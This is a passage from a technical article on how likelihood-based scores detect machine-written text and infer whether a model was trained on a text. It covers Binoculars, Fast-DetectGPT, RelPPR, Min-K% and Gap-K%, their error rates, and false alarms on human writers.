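A model writing at that temperature is therefore about 14 times as likely to produce text A as text B. Comparing a text's probability at the two temperatures provides evidence of machine authorship that perplexity alone does not. Kempton and colleagues derive their statistic from this distortion. Computing the statistic doesn't require knowing the source model, but the method relies on the source having used this kind of decoding. Jiang and colleagues describe a newer method, NTS (2026), which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to temperature.

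### Shuffling the text

Like DetectGPT, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares a text with an altered version, but it alters the text by shuffling. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and keeps the paragraphs in their original order. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. A small model, GPT-Neo, then computes the perplexity of the original and shuffled versions.

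La Cava and Tagarelli hypothesize that models keep neighboring sentences consistent without planning the whole text, and that shuffling therefore disrupts machine writing more than human writing. In their data, perplexity varied less across machine texts than across human texts before shuffling, and more afterwards.

The detector computes five numbers from the two perplexities. If shuffling raises the perplexity from 12 to 18, the sum is 30, the difference 6, the ratio 1.5, the log of the ratio 0.41 and the percentage change 50%. The detector checks whether each number is more typical of human or machine texts from the same domain, such as news or reviews, and labels the text by majority vote. It can also leave a text unclassified if its values are typical of neither.

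Three of the five votes are based on the same number, written as the ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change. If the detector used the exact distributions of that number in human and machine texts, these three votes would always agree and, as a majority, decide the result. They can differ only because the detector fits a separate approximate curve to each.

La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot because it trains no neural network and needs no access to the source model. But it still needs labeled examples, because it fits those curves to known human and machine texts from each domain. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need labeled examples only to choose a threshold.

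## How often are these detectors of machine-written text wrong?

Two studies from 2026 tested the same zero-shot detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, at a false positive rate of 1% and got very different results. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of machine-written texts and Binoculars caught 93.5%. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the detectors on text from 23 versions of language models and found that Fast-DetectGPT caught a median of 4.3% and Binoculars a median of 2.5%.

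The tests probably differ most in how models produced the text. The high figures are for texts that models wrote from scratch, and the low ones are for scientists' abstracts that models rewrote.

### Writing from scratch and rewriting

Perrone and Romano tested rewriting as well. They collected 1,800 human texts, split evenly between news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters wrote a new text on the same topic, and rewrote both the human text and their own without changing the meaning.

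| Text to detect | Fast-DetectGPT, TPR | Binoculars, TPR | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 91.2% | 93.5% | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Model's own text, rewritten by the model | 78.3% | 83.0% | 0.971 | 0.952 |
| Human text, rewritten by the model | 30.8% | 15.1% | 0.874 | 0.666 |

Running machine-written text through the model a second time did little to hide it, but both detectors missed most of the human texts that the model had rewritten. One likely reason is that a rewrite has to keep the author's facts, names and order of ideas, so much of what was hard to predict in the original remains.

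The models changed human texts more than their own, which complicates the comparison. The average edit distance was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for the models' texts, where 0 means no change. Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap to who wrote the first draft. Still, one might expect heavier rewriting to make detection easier, since it replaces more of the author's wording with the model's.

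Simpler scores can do worse than guessing on rewritten text. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of detectors and uses it to repeat earlier experiments, including one in which six models worked on BBC news articles. The table gives AUROCs for two of those models.

| Task | Log-likelihood, ChatGPT | Log-likelihood, Qwen2-7B | Entropy, ChatGPT | Entropy, Qwen2-7B | Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT | Fast-DetectGPT, Qwen2-7B |
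|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.338 | 0.351 | 0.449 | 0.460 | 0.268 | 0.286 |
| Polish | 0.524 | 0.302 | 0.403 | 0.347 | 0.731 | 0.595 |
| Expand | 0.630 | 0.396 | 0.506 | 0.444 | 0.780 | 0.600 |
| Write from scratch | 0.945 | 0.755 | 0.710 | 0.583 | 0.991 | 0.962 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score usually ranked the human original as more machine-like than the model's version. Log-likelihood scored below 0.5 on rewrites by four of the six models, and entropy did so on polished text from all six. This may be because news writing is already predictable, and a model that has to rephrase an article can't reuse the journalist's obvious wording. AUROC also varies with the kind of text. For text that ChatGPT had polished, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.524 on news articles but 0.854 on stories.

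Reversing the rule for these scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the scores differ in the expected direction when a model writes from scratch, and an operator usually doesn't know which task the model was given.

### Abstracts from 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno started with 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They used 23 model versions, which OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then expanded them into a new abstract. The table shows the share of rewrites that each detector caught for eight of the versions.

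| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 7.6% | 3.4% |

The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of human abstracts, so a detection rate of 0.1% means the detector flagged machine rewrites less often than human writing. A looser threshold wouldn't have helped much, since the median AUROCs were only 0.65 and 0.67. GPT-4 was the oldest version tested and one of the hardest to detect, so detection didn't get steadily harder with newer models.

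Rewriting alone can't explain why these rates are lower than Perrone and Romano's. Both studies ran Binoculars with the same Falcon models, but it caught 15.1% of rewrites in Perrone and Romano's study and a median of 2.5% in Nakajima and Mizuno's. The studies also differed in subject matter, the models that generated the text, and decoding settings. Perrone and Romano sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens, which makes text more predictable and easier to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno used a temperature of 1.0. They also ran Fast-DetectGPT with a weaker scoring model, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, while Perrone and Romano used two versions of Llama 3 8B.

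A low detection rate also makes each flag less reliable. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts and a model rewrote 200 of them. A detector with a TPR of 4.3% and an FPR of 1% would correctly flag about nine rewrites and wrongly flag eight human abstracts, so almost half of its flags would be wrong. With a TPR of 91.2%, it would flag about 182 rewrites and the same eight human abstracts.

### Whole texts by recent models

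The detectors can also miss text that a model wrote in full. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models review scientific papers. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged none of the human reviews in a calibration set.

Fast-DetectGPT detected all of the reviews that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote from a basic prompt, and Binoculars detected 51%. Saha and colleagues then tested both detectors on a harder set of reviews, which used more varied prompts and five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this set, Fast-DetectGPT detected 72% of the reviews from basic prompts and Binoculars detected 22%. The rates were 63% and 14% when the model expanded on points from a human review.

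Peer reviews can also be used to test how much the missing prompt matters, because whoever checks a review has the paper it is about. Saha and colleagues put the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion in front of each review before scoring it. On basic-prompt reviews in the harder set, this raised the TPR of plain log-likelihood from 46% to 60%, but Fast-DetectGPT's only from 72% to 75%. It also caused more false alarms on reviews that people had written and a model had polished, with Fast-DetectGPT's rate rising from 4.6% to 9.5%. This may be because the paper makes human reviews easier to predict too.

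Machine-written passages in mathematical papers were even harder to detect. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed a proof or a paragraph from a paper and had a model write a replacement, with the rest of the paper as context. At an FPR of 0.1%, neither Fast-DetectGPT nor Binoculars caught more than 1.3% of the passages from five leading commercial models. The paper's own trained detectors caught around 90% or more at the same FPR, so the passages contained signs of machine writing that the two zero-shot scores missed.

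Deliberate rewording to avoid detection can lower all these rates further.

### How an instruction moves the score

Wang and colleagues found that a hidden instruction made machine text much harder for Fast-DetectGPT to detect. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continued human texts without an instruction, the detector's average AUROC over seven datasets was 0.715. With an instruction, such as to continue for about 150 words, the average was 0.515.

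Fast-DetectGPT subtracts a text's surprisal from the cross-entropy between two scoring models, then divides by a measure of spread. Removing the division changed the average AUROC by at most 0.007 in these tests, so the cause must lie in the subtraction.

On most datasets the difference shrank because the cross-entropy fell while the surprisal hardly changed. Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and divergence. Its fall came mainly from lower entropy on question answering, where the scoring models' predictions became more certain, and mainly from lower divergence on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, where their predictions became more similar.

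Here is an invented example, in nats per token:

| | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first scoring model | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Divergence between the models | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Surprisal of the text | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cross-entropy minus surprisal | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Binoculars score | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The text's surprisal is as low as before, but its expected surprisal under the models is now low too, so the text no longer stands out. Human text typically has a difference near 0 and a Binoculars score near 1, and the instructed text has moved most of the way to those values. Binoculars flags scores below 0.901, so it would not flag this text.

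Stories were an exception. Their surprisal itself went up because the hidden prompt led the model to write more varied stories, which is the capybara problem from the previous section.

The size of the effect depends on the scoring models. Wang and colleagues mainly used two small Qwen3.5 models, with which Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.521 on OLMo's instructed text. With Falcon-7B, from the model family that Binoculars' developers chose, the AUROC on the same text was 0.827. Instructions therefore don't make Binoculars fail with every scoring model. But it can still do poorly with Falcon, as it did on the abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

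### A score based on entropy peaks

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, the relative height of the peaks in a text's entropy. They suggest that a chatbot's text has long predictable stretches broken by a few points where it could continue in several ways, often where the next word is a connective such as "however". The scoring model's entropy rises sharply at those points. In their view, people spread information more evenly so that readers can follow.

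The score needs one scoring model and one forward pass. A token $t$ is a peak if its entropy $H_t$ is higher than that of the tokens on either side. To measure how far a peak stands out, go left until the entropy exceeds the peak's or the text ends, and note the lowest value on the way. Do the same on the right. The peak's **prominence** is its height above the higher of the two low points:

$$\mathrm{Prom}(t) = H_t - \max(a_t, b_t)$$

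where $a_t$ is the low point on the left and $b_t$ is the low point on the right. The final score, called the Relative Peak Prominence Rate (RelPPR), divides the prominence per token by the average entropy. The text's length cancels out, which leaves

$$\mathrm{RelPPR} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{peaks}} \mathrm{Prom}(t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i}$$

A high value suggests machine writing. Take two invented texts of seven tokens, each with peaks at tokens 2, 4 and 6:

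| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, entropy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine text, entropy | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

The prominences in the human text are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 3/18, or 0.17. In the machine text they are 2, 2.5 and 1, which gives a score of 5.5/10, or 0.55. The machine text has lower peaks than the human text, but they rise from a much lower base.

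In the main test, five recent open models followed instructions to write text for seven datasets, and the detectors didn't have access to the model that wrote each text.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.871 |
| Average entropy | 0.812 |
| Average surprisal | 0.772 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 |
| Peak prominence, not divided by entropy | 0.597 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 |

Low average entropy alone was already good evidence, while the peaks alone were weak. Much of RelPPR's performance therefore comes from dividing by the average entropy, although the combination did better than either part. On polished news articles, however, the entropy difference was reversed, so RelPPR might have trouble with such texts because it also relies on entropy.

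RelPPR ranked first with seven of the nine scoring models that Wang and colleagues tried on OLMo's text. With Falcon-7B, it scored 0.602, far below Binoculars at 0.827. It also did worse than Binoculars when the detectors could use the source model, with an average AUROC of 0.727 compared with 0.900. It reached 0.961 on WritingPrompts stories in the main test, but was close to guessing on short biomedical answers.

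### Is human writing more uneven?

Many descriptions of AI detection seem to claim the opposite, that human writing is more uneven, or "bursty". Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, explain that burstiness here means variation in sentence length and structure. The two claims could both be true, because a text can have sentences of very similar length and still have sharp changes in entropy from one token to the next.

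Wang and colleagues' results also depend on the measure of unevenness. When the source model scored the text, peak prominence had an average AUROC of 0.404 if it was not divided by the text's average. Human text therefore tended to have larger absolute peaks, as the popular claim suggests, and machine text was more uneven only relative to its low average.

### False alarms on people's writing

An operator can choose a zero-shot detector's false positive rate by adjusting the threshold, but only for the kind of writing used to set it. The rate can carry over well to new writing of the same kind. When Saha and colleagues set thresholds on NeurIPS conference reviews from 2013 to 2015, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 0.2% of other human-written reviews and Binoculars flagged 0.0%. But NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so even a 0.2% rate would mean about 150 false accusations if people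 had written them all.

The rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Some conferences let reviewers polish their own text with a model, so flagging a polished human review is a mistake under their rules. On the harder set, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 4.6% of such reviews and Binoculars 0.1%. But Perrone and Romano count a flag on a rewritten human text as correct, so a detector that ignores light editing would look accurate under the conferences' definition and poor under theirs.

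The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested several popular detectors on essays by non-native English writers. According to Chambers and Kelley, the detectors were more likely to flag these essays than writing by native speakers, and the essays often had low perplexity. People with a smaller English vocabulary tend to use common words, which a language model can predict easily.

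Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant difference only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and other detectors may perform differently. Even if the result is correct, it is reassuring only for long essays. People also submit short texts, which give any detector less evidence to work with.

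This bias is easiest to explain for a detector that simply flags low perplexity. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars allow for how predictable the context is, which should reduce the bias. As mentioned earlier, scores of this kind didn't rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing, whereas absolute scores did. That result is only indirect evidence, because formal writing differs from second-language writing.

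Chambers and Kelley studied autistic writers, some of whom have reported false accusations. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 communities for autistic people and 12 general ones. OpenAI's 2019 detector, a classifier trained to recognize GPT-2's writing, flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism communities were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. It then flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism communities and 1.2% of the others.

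The difference was statistically significant, but the groups are only approximate, because anyone can post in either kind of community. Some of the more recent posts may also have been machine-written, in which case flagging them was correct. Predictability doesn't seem to explain the difference. The detector flagged low-perplexity posts more often, but posts from the autism communities had slightly higher perplexity on average. The result therefore provides little evidence about detectors that rely on likelihood.

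In a 2023 survey, 10% of US teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, according to Chambers and Kelley. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can suspect AI use without a detector, so these figures are not detector error rates.

### How trained classifiers compare

Unlike the detectors in this section, commercial products such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of labeled human and machine texts. They can use any pattern that separates the two, not just predictability, so their results aren't evidence for or against likelihood scores.

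On Saha and colleagues' harder set, Pangram caught 97% of the reviews that models wrote from basic prompts, and GPTZero caught 96%. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as fully AI-generated, and GPTZero labeled 3.4%. The human reviews were public and may have been in the detectors' training data, in which case the detectors would do worse on new reviews.

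Pangram raised even fewer false alarms on Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts, one in 5,000. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars almost never caught GPT-5's rewrites, so a trained classifier can easily recognize some text that has ordinary likelihood scores.

Trained classifiers can fail suddenly when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on rewrites by Meta's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. At a 1% false positive rate, these classifiers caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 97.4% for classifiers trained on Muse-Glimmer.

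### Famous texts

The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, well below the threshold, so the detector classifies it as machine-written. Memorization causes this error. A model that has memorized a text usually ranks the correct next word first but still gives some probability to other words. The actual surprisal is then lower than the expected surprisal, which is the pattern Binoculars uses to identify machine writing.

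Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 90% at every step and gives ten other words 1% each. The surprisal of the correct word is 0.11 nats, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If we use the same model in both roles, so that the cross-entropy equals the entropy, the Binoculars score is about 0.19, much lower than the score of a typical machine-written text.

A reader would recognize the Constitution, so this error does little harm. Quotations are a more practical problem. Suppose a 1,000-token essay contains a quotation that the model has memorized as in the example above, and the writer's own words have a surprisal and a cross-entropy of 2.5 nats per token. If the quotation is 300 tokens long, the essay scores 0.93 and passes. At 500 tokens, the score falls to 0.85 and Binoculars flags the essay, although people wrote all of it.

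## How could a text's probabilities show that a model was trained on it?

Training lowers a model's surprisal on the training text, so unusually low surprisal is evidence that a text was in the training data. This effect is useful for membership inference, and it also makes Binoculars mistake the US Constitution for machine writing. The evidence can be strong for a text that appeared thousands of times, but training may barely lower the surprisal of a text that appeared once in a huge corpus.

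### What training does to a token's probability

At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actual token more likely. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, write out the size of this push. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the surprisal with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

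$$p(v \mid x_{<i}) - \mathbb{1}[v = x_i]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Suppose the actual token had a probability of 20% and a rival had 70%. The derivatives are −0.8 and 0.7. Training pushes each logit in the opposite direction, so the actual token gains and the rival loses. If the actual token already had a probability of 99%, its derivative would be only −0.01, and the text would hardly change the model.

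But training can't adjust these logits one by one, because the same parameters produce the model's predictions for every text. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and later texts move them in other directions. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge corpus, usually uses each text only once. Fine-tuning usually repeats a much smaller dataset several times and leaves a clearer trace.

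To test what makes training examples easier to detect, Shi and colleagues hid examples from standard test sets in 27 million tokens of ordinary training text and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture once. They used their own score, Min-K% (explained below), to separate the hidden examples from similar unseen ones. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC was 0.91, but it fell to 0.64 with a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step smaller. Detection got easier when they inserted more copies of each example. Real training corpora can contain trillions of tokens, so a single copy there is probably much harder to detect.

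A larger corpus can also make a text easier to detect. News articles became harder to detect when the model trained on more news, but the test questions became easier to detect when Shi and colleagues mixed them into more web text. They suggest that the questions stood out more in the larger corpus, and that models memorize unusual items more strongly.

The proof by Koike and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how repetition should count in an ideal case. If a model fits its training data perfectly, the probability it gives a text equals the text's share of the training set. Suppose a text appears $k$ times among $N$ training texts, and a random piece of human writing has probability $q$ of being that text. The likelihood ratio for membership is then

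$$\frac{k}{Nq}$$

which is the actual number of copies divided by the number expected by chance. A private letter with an expected count of 0.001 that appears once has a ratio of 1,000. A greeting with an expected count of 1,000 that appears 1,001 times has a ratio of 1.001, so its high probability says almost nothing about whether a particular copy was included.

### Trained on, memorized or reproduced

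Low surprisal can support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Membership means that the training set included the text. Memorization means that the model can reproduce the text word for word or nearly so. Reproduction means that the model outputs the text in response to a particular prompt.

A model can be trained on a text without memorizing it. It can also memorize a passage without being trained on a particular document that contains it, because it may have seen the passage quoted elsewhere. Whether membership in the training data or reproduction of the text matters depends on the dispute. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) cites the lawsuit in which *The New York Times* accuses OpenAI of training on its articles without permission, which is an accusation about membership. Someone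 who worries that a chatbot will reveal their home address is worried about reproduction. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) similarly distinguishes membership inference from model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the training data.

A model may not reproduce a text even if it has memorized it. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 90%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will reproduce the passage every time once it has started. If the software samples at a temperature of 1, the chance of an exact copy is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The passage's surprisal is 0.105 nats per token in both cases.

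A model can fail to reproduce a passage even when the passage's Min-K% score suggests the model was trained on it. Shi and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. They cut the first four books into about 1,000 passages and picked out 188 whose Min-K% scores were still close to those from the original Llama 2. They then gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of the 188 passages and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated at least one continuation as closely similar to the real one for only 10 passages, and close similarity is a weaker standard than a word-for-word match. More samples or different prompts might have produced more matches.

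After unlearning, the model could still answer that Hedwig is a white owl. But reviews and fan pages also mention Hedwig, so a correct answer is not evidence that a model was trained on the Harry Potter books.

### Allowing for easy text

The simplest membership score is the text's average surprisal, which this literature calls the loss. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, find that simple, short texts get high probabilities whether or not the model was trained on them. Chang and colleagues add that a training text can have a high loss if it is complex, for example because it switches between languages. Other scores therefore use an estimate of how surprising the text would have been if the model had not been trained on it.

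One estimate comes from zlib, an ordinary compression program. The score divides the text's total surprisal by its compressed length:

$$\frac{-\log p(x)}{\mathrm{zlib}(x)}$$

A 100-token poem might have a surprisal of 200 bits and compress to 1,800 bits, while a 100-token price list has a surprisal of 150 bits and compresses to 750. The list has the lower loss, but the poem has the lower ratio of surprisal to compressed size, 0.11 compared with 0.20, so the zlib score ranks the poem as more likely to be training text. The score is much like the complexity correction for images, except that it divides instead of subtracting. It mainly corrects for repetition, because this kind of compressor can't account for sentences that are easy to predict from their grammar or because they state a well-known fact.

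A second language model, called a reference model, can allow for those things. The score is the difference between the two models' average surprisals:

$$\frac{1}{L}\big[-\log p_{\text{target}}(x) + \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose a news article has an average loss of 2.4 nats per token under the model being tested and 2.9 under the reference model, while a proverb has losses of 1.0 and 1.1. Subtracting the reference loss gives −0.5 for the article and −0.1 for the proverb. By this measure, the article is the better candidate for training text, although its loss under the tested model is much higher.

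Ideally, the reference model would have trained on similar data that did not include the text. Chang and colleagues note that such data is hard to find when developers keep their corpora secret, and that training a model on it is extremely expensive. Researchers often use a smaller model from the same family instead. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model had trained on the same data as the larger one, so it had probably trained on the text too. In that case, the subtraction works only to the extent that the smaller model retains less of its training data than the larger one does.

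### Min-K%: look only at the least likely tokens

Shi and colleagues proposed a score that needs no second model. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a training text is less likely to contain such words. Min-K% keeps the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

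where $M$ is the set of positions kept. A value closer to zero suggests training. Shi and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. *WildTrace* (2026) still uses 20 for both Min-K% and its successor, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares its new method with all the scores described so far.

Here are two invented texts of ten tokens each, in nats:

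| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisals | eight tokens at 1, two at 9 | ten tokens at 2.6 |
| Average surprisal | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Min-20% | −9 | −2.6 |

Perplexity can't distinguish between these texts. Min-20% averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely tokens in each and ranks text B as much more likely to be training text. Text A could be a simple sentence that contains an unusual name. If the model had trained on that sentence many times, it should have learned to give the name a higher probability.

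The reasoning is weaker for a sentence that appeared only once in training, because one exposure may not have been enough for the model to learn the name. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Min-K%++* that some training texts are rare or inherently hard to learn, so their tokens can have low probabilities even when they are the most likely continuations.

### Min-K%++: compare each token with the alternatives

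Their solution is to standardize each token's log-probability by the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that the model's own prediction implies:

$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

The final score is the average of the lowest $k$% of these values, and a high score suggests training. The formula for $\mu_i$ is the formula for entropy without its minus sign, so $\mu_i = -H_i$. Since $\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is $-s_i$, the token score is

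$$z_i = \frac{H_i - s_i}{\sigma_i}$$

It measures how far a token's surprisal falls below the expected surprisal.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two predictions over ten tokens that each give the actual token a probability of 20%. The table's probabilities for the other tokens are invented. In the flat prediction, the remaining 80% is split equally among the other nine tokens. In the confident prediction, one other token has 72% and the remaining eight have 1% each.

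| | Flat prediction | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal $s$ (nats) | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Entropy $H$ (nats) | 2.26 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Min-K%++ token score | 2.00 | −0.57 |

The loss and Min-K% treat these tokens alike. Min-K%++ counts the token in the flat prediction as evidence that the model was trained on the text, because it was the most likely token, and counts the other token as evidence against. On WikiMIA, the flawed benchmark mentioned earlier, subtracting the mean raised the AUROC for LLaMA-13B from 0.680 to 0.773, and also dividing by the standard deviation raised it to 0.848.

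Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing theoretically that training tends to put training examples at or near local peaks of the model's probability. They checked this on an image model and found that changing single pixels in its training images lowered their likelihood. But changing a pixel could also make a new photograph less likely, so a check on training images alone can't show that the peaks come from training. Zare Zade and colleagues make the same objection about text, arguing that when training texts and new texts come from the same distribution, both can lie near a peak. This can happen because a new sentence often continues with the most likely word.

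### Gap-K%: compare each token with the model's favorite

Kwak and Kim replace the mean with the log-probability of the model's top choice:

$$g_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \max_v \log p(v \mid x_{<i})}{\sigma_i}$$

The gap is zero if the actual token was the one the model considered most probable, and negative otherwise. In the table above, it is 0 for the flat prediction and −1.07 for the confident one. Kwak and Kim show that two tokens can have the same Min-K%++ score when one prediction was uncertain and the other was confidently wrong. Gap-K% penalizes the confident error more, because training most strongly lowers the probability of a wrong token when the model ranked it first.

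Gap-K% then averages the gaps over a sliding window, usually of three or six tokens, and takes the mean of the lowest 20% of these averages. With a window of three, a single gap of −3 between two tokens with no gap averages −1, while a run of three gaps of −2 averages −2, so the run counts more than the single larger gap. Kwak and Kim give runs more weight on the grounds that models memorize continuous stretches of text.

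The difference at the level of single tokens is small. With Pythia-12B on WikiMIA, the gap was larger than three standard deviations for 35.5% of tokens in training texts and 39.9% in other texts. Smoothing also accounts for much of the improvement over Min-K%++:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.726 |
| Top choice instead of the mean | 0.723 |
| Min-K%++ with smoothing | 0.738 |
| Gap-K% (both changes) | 0.748 |

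When Kwak and Kim shuffled the tokens before smoothing the gaps, the AUROC was only 0.729, which supports the idea that evidence of training clusters in runs of adjacent tokens.

A Gap-K% score of exactly zero means that every token was the model's top prediction. Given the first token, the model would therefore reproduce the whole text if it always chose the most likely next token. But any text the model generated this way would also score zero, even if it was never in the training data.

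### One formula, two conclusions

The same ambiguity affects the other scores. With a single model, Fast-DetectGPT, the detector from Bao and colleagues, also uses $H_i - s_i$, but sums it over the whole passage before dividing by the combined spread. Min-K%++ standardizes each token separately and keeps only the lowest scores. If it kept all of them and $\sigma_i$ were the same at every position, the Fast-DetectGPT score would be $\sqrt{L}$ times the Min-K%++ score, so the earlier 100-token text with a Fast-DetectGPT score of about 3 would have a Min-K%++ score of about 0.3. A high score counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text in Fast-DetectGPT, but that the model trained on it in Min-K%++.

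Other membership scores also have counterparts among detectors of machine-written text. The neighborhood attack compares a text's loss with the average loss of slightly altered versions, and Shi and colleagues call it identical to DetectGPT. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) explains Min-K%++ in terms of curvature, as Mitchell and colleagues did for DetectGPT. Zare Zade and colleagues use the tested model, run at a different temperature, as the reference model. A small change in temperature changes a token's log-probability by an amount that is again proportional to $H_i - s_i$.

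Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested membership scores on machine-written text. They scored Wikipedia texts with GPT-Neo 2.7B, whose training data is public. They compared the same set of training texts first with human-written texts from outside the training data, then with versions that various models wrote by continuing the first 30 tokens of each human-written text. The table gives AUROCs for identifying the training texts.

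| Author of the other texts | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

When GPT-Neo's own continuations were paired with real training text, Min-K%++ ranked the continuation as more likely to be training text in almost 98% of pairs. It made the same mistake with other models' writing, though less often. A publisher that used a chatbot to write some of its articles could therefore get high membership scores for articles that the tested model was not trained on.

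The reference score failed badly only on GPT-Neo's own writing, though it also fell below chance, to 0.409, on text that a Pythia model wrote. This is probably because text from Llama or GPT-3.5 is predictable to the reference model too, so the subtraction removes most of the effect, whereas GPT-Neo's own text is especially predictable to GPT-Neo. The zlib score did not fail on any model's text. Koike and colleagues found that machine-written text compresses better than human writing, so its compressed length falls along with its surprisal. For the same reason, the zlib score was one of the worst detectors of machine-written text in their tests.

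## Do tests for training text work when the comparison is fair?

The high scores of Min-K%++ and similar tests on WikiMIA are weak evidence that the tests can detect whether a model was trained on a text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues built WikiMIA in 2023 from Wikipedia event pages, using pages from before 2017 as training texts and pages from 2023 onward as unseen texts. A model from the years in between can have trained on only the first group. But the groups also differ in dates, subjects and vocabulary, so a test can separate them without detecting any effect of training.

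### Classifiers that never see the model

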